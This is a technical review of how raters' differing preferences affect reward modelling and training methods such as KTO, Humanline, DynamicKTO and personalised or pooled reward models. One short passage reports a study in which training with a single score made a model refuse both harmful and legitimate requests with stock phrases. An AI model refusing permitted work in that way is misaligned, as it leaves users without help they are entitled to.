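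If raters differ in stable ways, a reward model that is given each rater's identity should make better predictions. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* with a model that starts from a set of shared preferences and adds an adjustment for each rater. They fitted the full model, then set every rater's adjustment to zero and compared the predictions.

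The 200 people sampled from Community Alignment had a median of 225 comparisons each. Removing the personal adjustments changed accuracy by 0.07 percentage points, well within the margin of error. The shared preferences alone improved accuracy by about three points over the original reward model. For people the model hadn't seen before, learning an adjustment from five comparisons lowered accuracy by about 1.2 points compared with using the shared preferences. Personal adjustments had no reliable benefit in PRISM either.

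To check that their method could find personal preferences, Eldagla and colleagues created artificial raters with known and often opposite tastes. Predictions that used an artificial rater's own fitted preferences were about 40 points more accurate than predictions that used another's. For real people, the difference was about zero. When the researchers planted opposite preferences in the PRISM data, accuracy rose from 54 to 83 percent. The method is therefore unlikely to have missed strong personal preferences of the kind they planted, though they acknowledge that it may have missed weaker preferences or ones that take a different form.

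This result is compatible with the disagreement about paragraphs and lists. When Movva and colleagues personalised only the preference between those formats, using up to 16 conversations per rater, their predictions improved by at most 1.1 percent on AUC, a standard measure of how well a model ranks preferred responses above rejected ones. Adjusting one feature known to divide people takes far less data than learning which of thousands of directions matter to each person. Real differences between raters can therefore add almost nothing to a general model's accuracy.

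The tests also don't show whether raters differ in how their preferences change across task domains. Suppose a rater gives warnings a weight of +1 in medical answers and −1 in coding answers. With equal numbers of each, a single adjustment for that rater would average out near zero, and the rater would look indifferent to warnings. However much data it has, a model can't detect this pattern without a separate adjustment for each combination of rater and domain.

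There are some hints of such interactions. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined 100 disagreements from each of two datasets and sorted them by cause. Raters disagreed about formatting, matters of taste, and refusals, including which of two refusals was better. They can disagree about refusals only if a request gives the model a reason to refuse, so what divides people depends partly on the task. But a list of causes doesn't show whether the same people change their standards between tasks. The public version of HelpSteer2, one of the datasets, also leaves out examples with high disagreement, which are the most useful for this question.

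*Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on rater disagreement, attributes such disagreement to the material being rated, the design of the task and the raters themselves, and notes that these sources can interact. For example, ambiguous wording may lead different groups to read the same text in systematically different ways.

### Unstable ratings

A rater's preferences may also seem to differ between domains because they are unstable within each one. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) compares the scores people gave when they rated very similar material more than once. In the PRISM dataset, the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 136 of 683 such pairs, or 20 percent. One participant rated the exchange "Hello" and "Hi there! How can I help you today?" three times, giving it scores of 10, 50 and 100.

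The researchers examined the 44 inconsistent cases in which the prompt, response and model were all identical. They attributed 25 to people having no real preference and 14 to people forming a preference on the spot. All the inconsistencies about generic content, such as greetings, fell into the first group, while those about values fell mostly into the second. That looks like a difference between task domains, but the researchers had decided the cause partly from the content. The sample also excluded consistent ratings, so it can't show which subjects people rate least reliably.

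Inconsistent raters can bias pooled ratings in one direction. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful prompts are, the less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower on a 100-point scale. Leaving out highly inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict for 18.6 percent of the prompts. If one domain had a larger share of inconsistent raters than another, its pooled ratings could suggest more tolerance of harm even if the consistent raters applied the same standard in both.

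Raters' preferences might also change over time. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that people who work under prolonged stress, or who read a lot of distressing material, come to prefer responses that offer immediate comfort and validation. They expect the effect to appear mainly in conversations about distress or loneliness, and hardly at all in neutral questions. In pooled data, this effect of working conditions would look like a difference between task domains.

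A small shift in some raters' choices could survive pooling. Suppose a fifth of the ratings come from strained raters, and strain raises the chance of choosing the comforting response by 15 percentage points. A pair that would otherwise split evenly would split 53 to 47, and a reward model would score the comforting response 0.12 points higher. More ratings wouldn't remove this bias. Raters who share working conditions may also shift together, which makes a large workforce less informative. If 1,000 raters worked in groups of 200 and the correlation within each group were 0.1, they would provide about as much information as 48 independent raters.

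These numbers are illustrative. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer a hypothesis and a plan for an audit, but no data showing that the effect occurs. The published evidence of psychological strain mostly concerns content moderators, who see violent and abusive material, and little of it covers people who compare chatbot responses.

Existing datasets also make the hypothesis hard to test. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that they typically contain the prompt, the responses, the choice and often a time, but don't reliably identify the rater. They rarely record what the rater had seen beforehand or how long the rater had been working. According to Ghafouri and colleagues, datasets more widely used than PRISM and PluriHarms lack the repeated items needed to check whether raters are consistent.

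### Labels from language models

Language models now produce some preference labels, and researchers have used monetary gambles to estimate prospect-theory parameters for these models too. In *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models*, Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni (2025) presented the open model Qwen-2.5-32B with 56 choices involving sums from 20 to 200, repeating each 100 times. They estimated an α of 1.062 for gains, a β of 0.932 for losses and a λ of 1.542. Probability weighting was almost absent for gains and moderate for losses.

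Corazzini and colleagues describe this as mild loss aversion, weaker than Tversky and Kahneman found in people. But because the exponents differ, the weight of a loss relative to an equal gain depends on its size. For a loss of x, this relative weight is 1.542 × x^(−0.13), or about 1.04 at 20 and 0.85 at 100. The fitted curve therefore gives losses less weight than gains for most of the sums in the experiment.

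The estimates also depended heavily on the prompt. When the researchers told the model that it was a man called Joseph or a woman called Kelly, λ fell to 0.80 and β to 0.60. The results were almost identical for the two personas, so having a persona apparently mattered much more than its gender. However, the fitted curve described choices involving losses less well in these conditions.

Different kinds of model also make different choices. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared the choices of 20 language models and 360 people on the same gambles. Models trained for mathematical reasoning, such as GPT-5.1, chose much as if they were maximising the average payoff, with correlations of 0.86 to 1 between the leading models' choices and that rule. Conversational models followed the rule less closely, with correlations below 0.5, and their answers changed with the order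 of the options and with whether the gambles were worded as gains or losses. Neither group closely resembled the human participants, and the highest correlation between a leading model and people was 0.42.

Ge and colleagues did not rely on λ because their gambles offered either only gains or only losses. When every outcome is a loss, a high λ has the same effect as very consistent choices, since both enlarge the differences in value between the options. Ge and colleagues instead compared how sensitive each model was to differences in value among losses and among gains.

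Switching to another model or changing the prompt could therefore change the attitude to risk behind a set of labels. It is less clear whether the labels would change too, because choosing the better of two answers is a different task from choosing a gamble. Both experiments used only money, so they don't show whether a language model treats time differently from money.

### What a direct test would need

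A direct test of domain differences would have the same people rate responses in several task domains, such as coding, medical advice and casual chat. If different people rated each domain, a difference between domains could be a difference between the groups of raters. Each rater would work on the domains in random order, so that fatigue or a distressing batch of prompts didn't always affect the same domain. The dataset would record the rater, domain and time of every choice, along with what the rater had just read.

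The responses would have to differ in ways that reveal gains and losses. For each request, researchers could write a baseline answer, a better one and a worse one, and give raters a common reference point by telling them that the user already has the baseline. Researchers could also state the consequences of each answer. In one version of a question, the user might lose 10 minutes by following the worse answer or save 10 minutes by following the better one, and in another version the amount might be €10. If researchers used both versions for the same coding and medical questions, they could separate the effect of the outcome domain (time or money) from that of the task domain (coding or medicine).

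Some pairs would appear again in a later session, with the responses in the opposite order, to separate firm disagreement from uncertainty. Ghafouri and colleagues also recommend including equivalent items in different words, to detect preferences that depend on phrasing, and several items about the same quality, to detect raters who understand a criterion differently. One person may take "helpful" to mean informative and another to mean reassuring. Both could answer consistently, so repeated items alone wouldn't reveal the difference.

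To analyse the choices, researchers could estimate how much weight each rater gives to a feature such as a serious error:

P(rater i prefers A to B in domain k) = σ((b + uᵢ + dₖ + cᵢₖ) × x)

Here x is 1 if only B contains the error, −1 if only A does, and 0 otherwise. The average weight is b, uᵢ is how far the rater generally departs from it, dₖ is how far the domain does, and cᵢₖ is the rater-by-domain term, which captures any change in one rater's standards between domains that other raters don't share. The researchers would fit the model with and without cᵢₖ, then compare the two versions' predictions on prompts that weren't used to fit either.

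If only dₖ improved the predictions, everyone's standards would shift in the same way between domains, and an ordinary reward model could learn the shift from the prompt. An improvement from uᵢ would show that raters differ in general strictness. Only an improvement from cᵢₖ would show that standards change between domains differently for different raters. To compare loss aversion across domains, the researchers would estimate separate weights for improvements and equally large deteriorations in each domain, then compare the ratios of the two weights.

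The test would need many comparisons per person. Suppose raters' true weights for an error within one domain have a standard deviation of 0.42, as large as the disagreement about paragraphs and lists, and that a typical rater picks the error-free answer three quarters of the time. If we estimated each rater's weight from 15 comparisons that tested it, only about a third of the variation in the estimates would reflect real differences between people. The share would rise to about 62 percent with 50 comparisons and 77 percent with 100. With too few comparisons, weak correlations between domains would be as hard to interpret as the near-zero correlations between money and time in the laboratory.

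Before interpreting a null result, researchers would also have to show that the analysis could have found an effect. Like Eldagla and colleagues, they could add a rater-by-domain difference of known size to the real data and check whether the model recovers it.

A limited version of the test may already be possible with PRISM, which identifies its raters. *MixDPO* (2026) notes that PRISM also distinguishes three kinds of conversation: unguided, about values, and about controversial subjects. Researchers could check whether adding a term for each combination of person and conversation type improves predictions. But in the data that Eldagla and colleagues used, the median participant had only 15 comparisons for testing across all three types. Participants also chose what to talk about, so any two people's conversations about controversial subjects may have had little in common.

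## Training experiments with a prospect-theory loss

Researchers have also trained language models with losses based on prospect theory. They choose a value function in advance and test what the trained model can do. These experiments can show which value function works best for training, but this may not be the one that describes the people who gave the ratings.

### How KTO works

KTO, whose value curve comes from research on monetary gambles, trains the language model without a separate reward model. Each training example consists of a prompt, one response and a label, "desirable" or "undesirable". When Ethayarajh and colleagues had only comparisons between responses, they labelled the preferred response desirable and the other undesirable. They call this assumption naive, since even when both responses are good, one is labelled undesirable.

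For each item, the training program takes four steps:

1. It computes the implied reward, r = log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)). Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives response y to prompt x, and π_ref(y|x) is the probability under a reference model, usually a copy from before this training. The reward is positive if training has made the response more probable.
2. It estimates the reference point z₀, which is the average implied reward of the model's own responses. Generating new responses would be slow, so the program matches each prompt in a small batch with the response to a different prompt and averages the rewards of these mismatched pairs. If the average is negative, it uses zero.
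3. It converts the distance from the reference point into a value, v. For a desirable response, v = λ_D × σ(β(r − z₀)). For an undesirable one, v = λ_U × σ(β(z₀ − r)).
4. It adjusts the model to reduce the average of λ − v, where λ is the weight for the item's label.

Suppose a response has an implied reward of 6, the reference point is 2, β is 0.1 and both weights are 1. Since σ(0.4) is about 0.60, the penalty is 0.40 if the response is desirable and 0.60 if it is undesirable. Training makes the response more probable if it is desirable and less probable if it is undesirable.

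Unlike the power function it replaces, the logistic curve levels off completely, and β sets how soon. Training corrects the model most strongly for responses near the reference point. A response 10 units away gets 79 percent of the maximum correction for a β of 0.1, but less than 3 percent of the maximum for a β of 0.5. Ethayarajh and colleagues point out that weak corrections far from the reference point can protect the model from mislabelled examples, but can also keep it from learning from important examples that are hard to learn.

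KTO's weights differ from loss aversion in prospect theory, where λ applies to outcomes below the reference point. KTO assigns weights by label, so a desirable response keeps the weight λ_D even if its implied reward is below the reference point z₀. The two schemes match only once training has moved every desirable response above the reference point and every undesirable one below it.

KTO applies the same β and weights to all its data. Responses in the same batch also share a reference point, even if one answers a coding question and another a medical one. KTO belongs to a family that Ethayarajh and colleagues call "human-aware losses", which also includes DPO. Their definition of the family, however, allows a different value function for every prompt and response.

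The shared reference point may also make rewards unstable during training. *Safe at the Margins* (2025), a study of safety training for Singlish, reports this instability with KTO and suggests that it occurs because the reference point makes the curve level off in the wrong places. The paper introduces a modified method, KTO-S.

### Changing the curve

In 2024, Ethayarajh and colleagues trained Zephyr-β-SFT, a small language model, with one pass through the UltraFeedback dataset. The model scored 53.5 on GSM8K, a set of math word problems, when trained with KTO and 40.0 when trained with DPO. They then varied KTO's other settings while keeping λ_U at 1.

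| Version of KTO | GSM8K (mathematics) | BBH (mixed reasoning) | HumanEval (coding) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default: β = 0.1, λ_D = 1 | 53.5 | 52.6 | 30.9 |
| β = 0.01 | 54.0 | 49.8 | 33.2 |
| β = 0.5 | 45.0 | 51.8 | 32.7 |
| λ_D = 0.5 | 47.0 | 30.5 | 32.2 |
| λ_D = 2 | 43.0 | 45.3 | 32.1 |
| No reference point | 49.5 | 49.0 | 30.7 |
| Concave everywhere | 42.5 | 43.2 | 30.6 |
| Straight line | 42.0 | 6.1 | 28.8 |

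The best setting seems to depend on the task. Raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered the mathematics score by 8.5 points but the BBH score by only 0.8, and the coding score rose slightly. Halving the weight on desirable responses lowered the BBH score by 22.1 points and the mathematics score by 6.5.

Some of these differences may be chance. The GSM8K scores are all multiples of 0.5, so the test probably had 200 questions. If so, the fall from 53.5 to 45.0 is a difference of 17 questions, and the margin of error for the difference between two independent scores would be about 10 points. Using the same questions for both models would narrow that margin somewhat. The drop on BBH is probably too large to be chance, but it isn't part of a steady trend, since a λ_D of 0.75 still gave 50.6. BBH counts only exact matches, so a model could lose many points by not writing its answers in the expected format.

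Even a reliable difference between tasks would be weak evidence about human value functions. UltraFeedback's labels are synthetic, so no human rater's loss aversion could have affected them. Each version of KTO also applied one curve to all the training data, and only the tests were divided by subject.

A further problem is that β acts on log-probabilities, which depend on the length of a response. Suppose training has raised the log-probability of each token (a word or part of a word) by 0.05 on average, the reference point is zero and β is 0.1. A 100-token chat reply then has an implied reward of 5, and a 1,000-token program has an implied reward of 50. Training corrects the log-probability of the chat reply about 35 times as strongly as that of the program. A lower β might therefore work better for code only because programs are long.

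The recommended weights also reflect the needs of training. Ethayarajh and colleagues advise choosing them so that

(λ_D × number of desirable responses) / (λ_U × number of undesirable responses)

is between 1 and 1.5. With ten undesirable responses for every desirable one, λ_D should be 10 to 15 times λ_U. A person's loss aversion wouldn't change because a dataset contained more bad examples.

After this adjustment, desirable responses count as much as undesirable ones or somewhat more, the reverse of human loss aversion. The setting closest to Tversky and Kahneman's λ of 2.25 was a λ_D of 0.5, which made undesirable responses count twice as much as desirable ones. It produced the lowest BBH score of any weights in the table. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that most benchmarks reward good answers more than they punish bad ones, and that the opposite weighting may work better for preventing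 toxic output.

The best ratio also differed between datasets. It was 4:3 in favour of desirable responses on a mixture of SHP, HH-RLHF and OpenAssistant, and 1:1 on UltraFeedback. The datasets differ in many ways, so this difference can't be attributed to the subject of the requests.

In 214 comparisons per method, people preferred KTO's response to the dataset's own answer 72.9 percent of the time, and DPO's 62.1 percent of the time. However, the evaluation excluded questions that required specific expertise, such as coding, so it can't show whether people's preference for KTO varied between specialist subjects and ordinary chat.

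### Contradictory labels

Pooled data can contain opposite judgements of the same responses. Suppose 60 percent of raters prefer A to B and 40 percent prefer B to A. Once KTO splits the comparisons into labels, A is desirable in 60 percent of its labels and B in 40 percent. If λ_D and λ_U both equal λ, the average penalty is

λ × (1 + 0.2 × (σ_B − σ_A)),

where σ_A and σ_B are the logistic values of the two responses, calculated as if both were desirable. Reducing the penalty means raising σ_A and lowering σ_B, so training favours A. With a majority of 51 percent, the factor 0.2 would shrink to 0.02, but training would still push in the same direction.

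Theorem 4.3 of the KTO paper contrasts this with DPO, which can leave the minority's choice more probable. In this example, the best DPO solution multiplies the original odds of A over B by (0.6/0.4)^(1/β), or about 58 when β is 0.1. If B was originally 99 times as probable as A, it is still about 1.7 times as probable after training. DPO learns a higher reward for A, but the penalty for drifting from the original model keeps B more probable. Each KTO update would instead raise A's probability relative to B's. The theorem doesn't establish how far this would go, and the updates shrink as responses move away from the reference point.

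Ethayarajh and colleagues see this result as an advantage of KTO, but warn that following the majority's preference conflicts with many theories of fairness, including the philosopher John Rawls's. In the earlier example about skipping a step, KTO would train the model to give the answer preferred by the 60 percent of raters who were thinking of a recipe, however dangerous that answer was for someone taking medicine.

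The majority rule depends on equal weights. From the same formula for the penalty, one can work out that training pushes a response up only if its share of desirable labels exceeds

λ_U / (λ_U + λ_D).

With equal weights, the threshold is 50 percent. If undesirable labels weighed 2.25 times as much as desirable ones, it would be about 69 percent, and training would make both A and B less likely and other responses more likely. With a 3:2 weighting towards desirable labels, the top of the recommended range, it would be 40 percent.

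The weights therefore set how much approval a response needs. A developer could choose different weights to require more approval for medical answers than for casual chat. This might be a sensible precaution, but it wouldn't require evidence that raters are more loss averse about medicine.

### Adding probability weighting

In *Humanline*, Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025) restore the probability weighting that KTO leaves out. They assume that people overestimate the chance of a model's most extreme responses and underestimate the chance of typical ones, as people do with monetary outcomes. In their theory, training works best when the model learns from responses in proportion to how likely people think those responses are.

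The method makes two changes to an existing training method such as DPO or KTO:

- Humanline clipping compares each token's probability under the current model with its probability under the reference model. It limits the ratio to a range, 0.22 to 4.48 in the main experiments, before the program calculates the loss.
- Humanline syncing regularly replaces the reference model with the version of the current model from one step earlier. The standard for judging a response therefore changes as the model improves.

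Clipping in PPO and GRPO, two common reinforcement-learning methods, is only loosely connected to human perception. Liu and colleagues first derive a procedure that rejects tokens at random, using a threshold proportional to a number drawn from a Beta(γ, 1) distribution, where γ is the probability-weighting parameter. They then prove that the fixed limits in PPO and GRPO are a limiting case of a more general version of this procedure. But at Tversky and Kahneman's γ of 0.61, the random number varies widely, with a mean of 0.38 and a standard deviation of 0.30. Turning it into a fixed positive limit also requires changing the distribution's second parameter, which the original derivation sets at 1. The clipping range is therefore set separately and doesn't come from measured human γ.

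Liu and colleagues tested the method by training Llama3-8B-Instruct to follow instructions. Online training, in which the model keeps generating new responses for a reward model to score, gave win rates 1.3 to 1.6 times those of offline training on a fixed set of responses. Adding the humanline changes to offline training closed the gap. With GRPO, the humanline version was also more than six times faster than online training.

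Most of the improvement came from syncing, and without it the model did as badly as after ordinary offline training. Clipping was also needed to close the gap completely. The results therefore support the combined method much more strongly than the idea that training should imitate human probability weighting.

In a mathematics experiment with a smaller model, Liu and colleagues generated new responses only once every 64 steps. The humanline version solved 59.3 percent of the MATH500 test problems, the same as fully online training. The same clipping range worked for mathematics and for following instructions. Syncing at every step worked well for instructions but made the mathematics training collapse, while syncing every 12 to 24 steps kept it stable. The best syncing schedule is therefore another setting that depends on the task for reasons unrelated to raters' preferences.

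Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the weighting curve for money may not apply to text. They also ask whether γ should differ for each user, but their experiments use the same settings for everyone.

### Settings that vary by task or safety category

Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Geospatial Knowledge Hallucination in Large Language Models*, varied KTO's curve within a single training run to reduce a model's errors about places. Their method, DynamicKTO, uses a β of 0.1 for questions about which places exist, 0.3 for relations between places, and 0.5 for attributes such as the length of a road. They argue that a higher β suits questions with easier, more fixed answers.

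| Question type | DynamicKTO | KTO, β = 0.1 | KTO, β = 0.3 | KTO, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existence of places | 57.2% | 43.3% | 43.0% | 41.7% |
| Relations | 42.6% | 39.1% | 38.3% | 37.4% |
| Attributes | 46.0% | 30.0% | 28.8% | 29.2% |

DynamicKTO averaged 48.6 percent accuracy across the three question types, compared with 37.5 percent for the best version with a fixed β. Wang and colleagues credit the varying β, but the results for individual question types make this explanation doubtful. Among the fixed settings, 0.1 was best for all three types. DynamicKTO also used 0.1 for questions about the existence of places, yet its accuracy on them was 14 points higher than the fixed version's. Changing β for the other questions may have helped indirectly, or the runs may have differed in some other way.

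However, accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 69.2 to 63.8 percent after DynamicKTO, but only to 69.0 percent after ordinary KTO. The experiment also doesn't test whether people's standards differ between subjects, because the questions about places have correct answers.

In *GuardPaint*, Dhoot, Dhiman and colleagues (2026) varied KTO's weights by safety category while training a model to repair unsafe images. Safe images had a weight of 1, nudity 5 and violence 12. These weights change how much each category counts, but all three categories share the same curve. Dhoot and colleagues complain that KTO has no other way to treat a missed unsafe image as worse than an unnecessary correction.

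They also had trouble with the reference point, which they calculated from safe images but applied to unsafe ones too. They eventually kept the weights but replaced KTO with binary classifier optimization, which let them set the reference point halfway between the two groups' averages. They describe the weights as preference ratios, but they chose them to penalize unsafe mistakes more heavily rather than estimating them from people's choices.

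Training can also use a separate loss for each criterion. In *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2026) trained simulated robots and vehicles with a KTO-style curve for safety labels and a different loss for preferences about task performance. For comparison, they also merged the feedback into one label that was positive only if the behaviour was both safe and preferred. In one group of simulated tasks, the merged version had an average reward of 0.06 and a safety cost of 1.70, where a cost below 1 counts as safe. The separate version had a reward of 0.28 and a cost of 0.29. Merging the labels also meant dropping the preference loss, so the information lost by merging may not explain the whole difference.

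Gong and colleagues then collected real human feedback on driving. A model that learned from people's overall preferences drove safely in 77 percent of trials, compared with 85 percent for the one that learned from separate feedback. There were apparently 60 trials per method, so the difference is about five trials.

*Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026) changes the reward according to whether the prompt is harmful. A reward model scores each response for safety, usefulness and honesty. For harmful prompts, the training reward puts safety first. For harmless ones, it uses a minimum to stop a safe but useless refusal from earning a high reward. The reward does not depend on gains or losses from a reference point.

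None of these methods estimates a value function from raters' choices. *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (2026) comes closer. It studies robots that learn from people's comparisons of robot behaviour. It applies a loss-averse value function and probability weighting to the possible outcomes of each action, then uses the results in a logistic model of people's choices. The loss-aversion parameter λ describes the person making the comparison, whereas KTO's weights apply to labels. The paper argues that ordinary reward learning can confuse what people value with how they weigh uncertainty. Researchers could in principle fit such a model separately to several task domains, if they knew which outcomes each rater had in mind and how likely the rater thought they were.

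## Reward models that keep domain differences

A reward model trained on pooled ratings can learn from the prompt to apply a different standard in each task domain, but it can't learn that one rater is stricter about medicine and another about code. Researchers have built reward models that keep more of the differences between task domains, response attributes, or people. Most of their tests measure accuracy, which is how often a model picks the response that a person preferred or that an answer key lists as better.

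### One model per task domain

In *RM-OPD*, Su, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained separate reward models for mathematics, code and safety, then combined them into one. These models are generative, meaning they write a critique of two responses before naming the better one. The training data were 74,000 comparisons, each with a known verdict.

To combine the specialists, the researchers used distillation, in which a "student" model learns to imitate "teachers". The student writes a critique of two responses, and the specialist for the relevant domain assigns a probability to each token of the critique. Training then moves the student's probability for each token toward the specialist's. For comparison, they trained a single model on the mixed data in the usual way. The table shows average accuracy for models built on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open language model.

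| Test | Separate specialists | Mixed training | Distilled from specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench | 72.6% | 70.1% | 71.6% |
| RewardBench | 92.0% | 89.1% | 91.5% |
| RewardBench 2 | 73.8% | 61.6% | 69.1% |
| JudgeBench | 69.7% | 57.8% | 69.3% |

Mixed training did worst on all four tests, and on JudgeBench it was no better than the original language model. Distillation closed at least 60 percent of the gap each time. Su and colleagues attribute mixed training's poor results to interference, where learning one domain changes the shared parameters in a way that hurts another. With a different base model, accuracy on mathematics fell from 96.4 to 92.6 percent as they added code and then safety data. But sharing also helped, since training on mathematics alone raised accuracy on code from 86.8 to 91.6 percent, about two thirds of the improvement from training on all three domains together.

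Unequal amounts of text across domains may explain some of the interference. During distillation, 63 percent of the tokens came from mathematics and only 15 percent from safety. When the researchers didn't correct for this, accuracy fell by 3.4 points on code and 2.5 points on safety.

These domains differ mainly in the skills they require, since checking a proof is a different task from finding a bug. The experiment therefore doesn't show that people apply different standards to mathematics and code. A specialist reward model for each domain can represent differences between domains but not between people. If raters disagreed about medical answers, a medical reward model would still pool their ratings.

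Researchers have also compared joint and separate training for the language models that answer users, with mixed results. In *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026), joint training raised a model's score for following instructions from 0.731 to 0.801 but lowered its score for calling software functions from 61.2 to 54.5. Adding a general reward restored the function-calling score but lowered the instruction-following score to 0.687. The developers chose to train separate experts and merge their parameters. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) found that joint training performed about as well as separate training followed by merging and took less computing time.

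### Several scores with weights that depend on the prompt

A reward model can also score several attributes of a response and let the prompt determine how much each one counts:

r(x, y) = w₁(x) × r₁(x, y) + … + w_K(x) × r_K(x, y)

Here x is the prompt, y the response, and K the number of attributes. Suppose response A scores 4 for accuracy and 1 for warmth, and response B scores 3 and 4. If the weights for a medical prompt are 0.8 for accuracy and 0.2 for warmth, A scores higher overall, 3.4 to 3.2. If the weights for a casual prompt are 0.4 and 0.6, B scores higher, 3.6 to 2.2. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) introduced ArmoRM, a model of this kind trained on ratings of individual attributes.

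Such ratings are expensive. Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, learned several scores from ordinary comparisons instead, by assuming that each comparison comes from one of K hidden groups:

P(A preferred to B) = w₁(x) × σ(r₁(x, A) − r₁(x, B)) + … + w_K(x) × σ(r_K(x, A) − r_K(x, B))

This formula averages the groups' probabilities of preferring A, not their scores. A small network called a router sets the weights based on the prompt. The researchers then adjusted the router with 50 examples for each criterion, such as humour or scientific rigour, and each example stated its criterion.

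They tested MiCRo on two datasets with ratings on several criteria. They turned the ratings into comparisons and mixed them, so the same two responses could appear with opposite labels. They also removed training pairs on which every criterion agreed. A single pooled score had an average accuracy of 65.9 percent on RPR, compared with 82.2 percent for MiCRo. The pooled score was right 88 percent of the time about humour but only 33 percent about scientific rigour, which is worse than guessing. The averages were much closer on HelpSteer2, at 76.3 percent for the pooled score and 78.3 percent for MiCRo.

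The gain on RPR comes partly from extra information, because the router was given examples that stated the criterion and the pooled score was not. The contradictory labels also caused much of the pooled score's poor performance. When Shen and colleagues trained both the pooled score and MiCRo on a large general dataset, the pooled score reached 80 percent on RPR and MiCRo reached 81 percent.

Weights that depend only on the prompt can differ between domains but not between users. If the input also describes the user, the router could in principle learn that one person values warmth in medical answers and another values it in chat. Shen and colleagues didn't test this with real people across domains, and they note that few public datasets contain detailed information about users.

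*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) adapts a reward model by giving it example comparisons. As the share of examples that favoured answering rose, the model became more accurate on requests that call for an answer and less accurate on those that call for a refusal. If the examples were one person's medical ratings, the model might learn that person's medical standards without retraining.

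Adding attribute scores can also make a reward model worse. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, chose the best of many responses by averaging an ordinary score with scores from a separate attribute model. This worked less well than the ordinary score alone, because good attribute labels are scarce and the attribute model was weak. Training both kinds of score on one shared network solved the problem. The ordinary score from that network did about as well alone as the combination did, so attribute labels can improve a single score even if the developer never uses the attribute scores directly.

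*Pragma-VL* (2026), which concerns models that handle both images and text, reports a much worse result for a single score. Training with a single score made the language model refuse both harmful and legitimate requests with stock phrases, while scoring attributes in parallel avoided this. Many developers use single-score reward models without this problem, so the failure may be specific to that training run or design.

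### One model per person or group

Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, gave each rater a reward model but let raters share most of its parameters. A shared network turns a response into a list of features, ψ(x, y), and rater i has a personal list of weights, θᵢ. The score is the sum of the features multiplied by the weights:

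rᵢ(x, y) = θᵢ · ψ(x, y)

All raters' comparisons help train the network, so a new rater needs to supply only enough of them to estimate θᵢ. If that is still too many, the developer can use one set of weights for each cluster of raters and assign each rater to the cluster whose weights best predict their choices. With more clusters, the weights fit individuals better, but there are fewer comparisons for estimating each set.

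Park and colleagues tested both versions on ratings of summaries of Reddit posts. With Llama 3 8B, personal models and a two-cluster model were both significantly more accurate than a pooled one. However, they used only the five most prolific raters, each with 5,373 training comparisons, far more than most raters provide. *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (2026) used 21 raters. Its pooled model was right 52.1 percent of the time, and its models for two clusters were right 53.2 and 52.7 percent. All three were barely better than guessing, so the differences between them mean little.

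Personal weights represent differences between people, and may also represent how one person's trade-offs change with the domain. If the network has one feature for warnings in medical answers and another for warnings in code, θᵢ can give them different weights. This requires the network to learn those features and the rater to have judged enough answers in both domains. The Reddit test involved only one task, so it doesn't show whether this works.

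A developer who needs a single language model for everyone must still combine the personal scores. Park and colleagues propose a family of rules for N raters:

R = (1/a) × log((e^(a × r₁) + … + e^(a × r_N)) / N)

As the setting a approaches zero, R becomes the average score. A very negative a makes R the lowest score any rater gives, and a very positive a makes it the highest. The developer therefore has to choose explicitly between overall benefit and protecting whoever is worst off, a choice that is implicit in ordinary training.

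Comparisons alone don't provide enough information for most of these rules. Suppose one rater scores response A 3 and response B 1, and another scores them 0 and 1. The average favours A, and the minimum favours B. Adding 5 to both of the second rater's scores changes none of that rater's choices, but the minimum now favours A, by 3 to 1. Only the average gives the same ranking whatever constants the developer adds to individual raters' scores. Park and colleagues assume in one theorem that all raters' scores have a common lower bound, but comparisons can't confirm this.

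Protecting the worst off also makes manipulation easier. In an example from the same paper, raters split 100 percent between two answers according to how strongly they favour each. The rule takes the lowest figure for each answer and rescales the two to total 100 percent. If all raters but one give the first answer 20 percent and the last rater honestly gives it 60, the result is 33 percent. By claiming about 87 percent instead, the last rater can raise the result to 60, however many other raters there are. Park and colleagues suggest charging raters for the effect of their reports on everyone else, which would be hard to arrange with paid annotators.

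### Sets of models for hidden groups

If nobody has recorded who gave each rating, a developer can look for a set of reward models that includes a good one for each group. In *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024) treat every comparison as a separate goal and call a model Pareto-optimal if it gets at least one comparison right that every other candidate gets wrong. In economics, the term usually describes an outcome where nobody can gain without somebody else losing, but here it concerns the labels a model can reproduce, not how well off each group is.

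The method starts with many random candidates and repeats these steps:

1. Put the comparisons in random order.
2. Go through them one by one, dropping every candidate that ranks the pair wrongly. If all the remaining candidates get it wrong, keep them all.
3. Add the last survivor to the next generation, then start again with a new order until the generation is full.
4. Change the new candidates slightly at random.

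When two groups contradict each other, the comparison that comes first determines which candidates survive, so different orders favour different groups. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues prove that the best model for each group is Pareto-optimal if the ratings contain no noise. Real ratings contain noise, so a candidate can also qualify as Pareto-optimal by reproducing a mistaken label that no other candidate reproduces.

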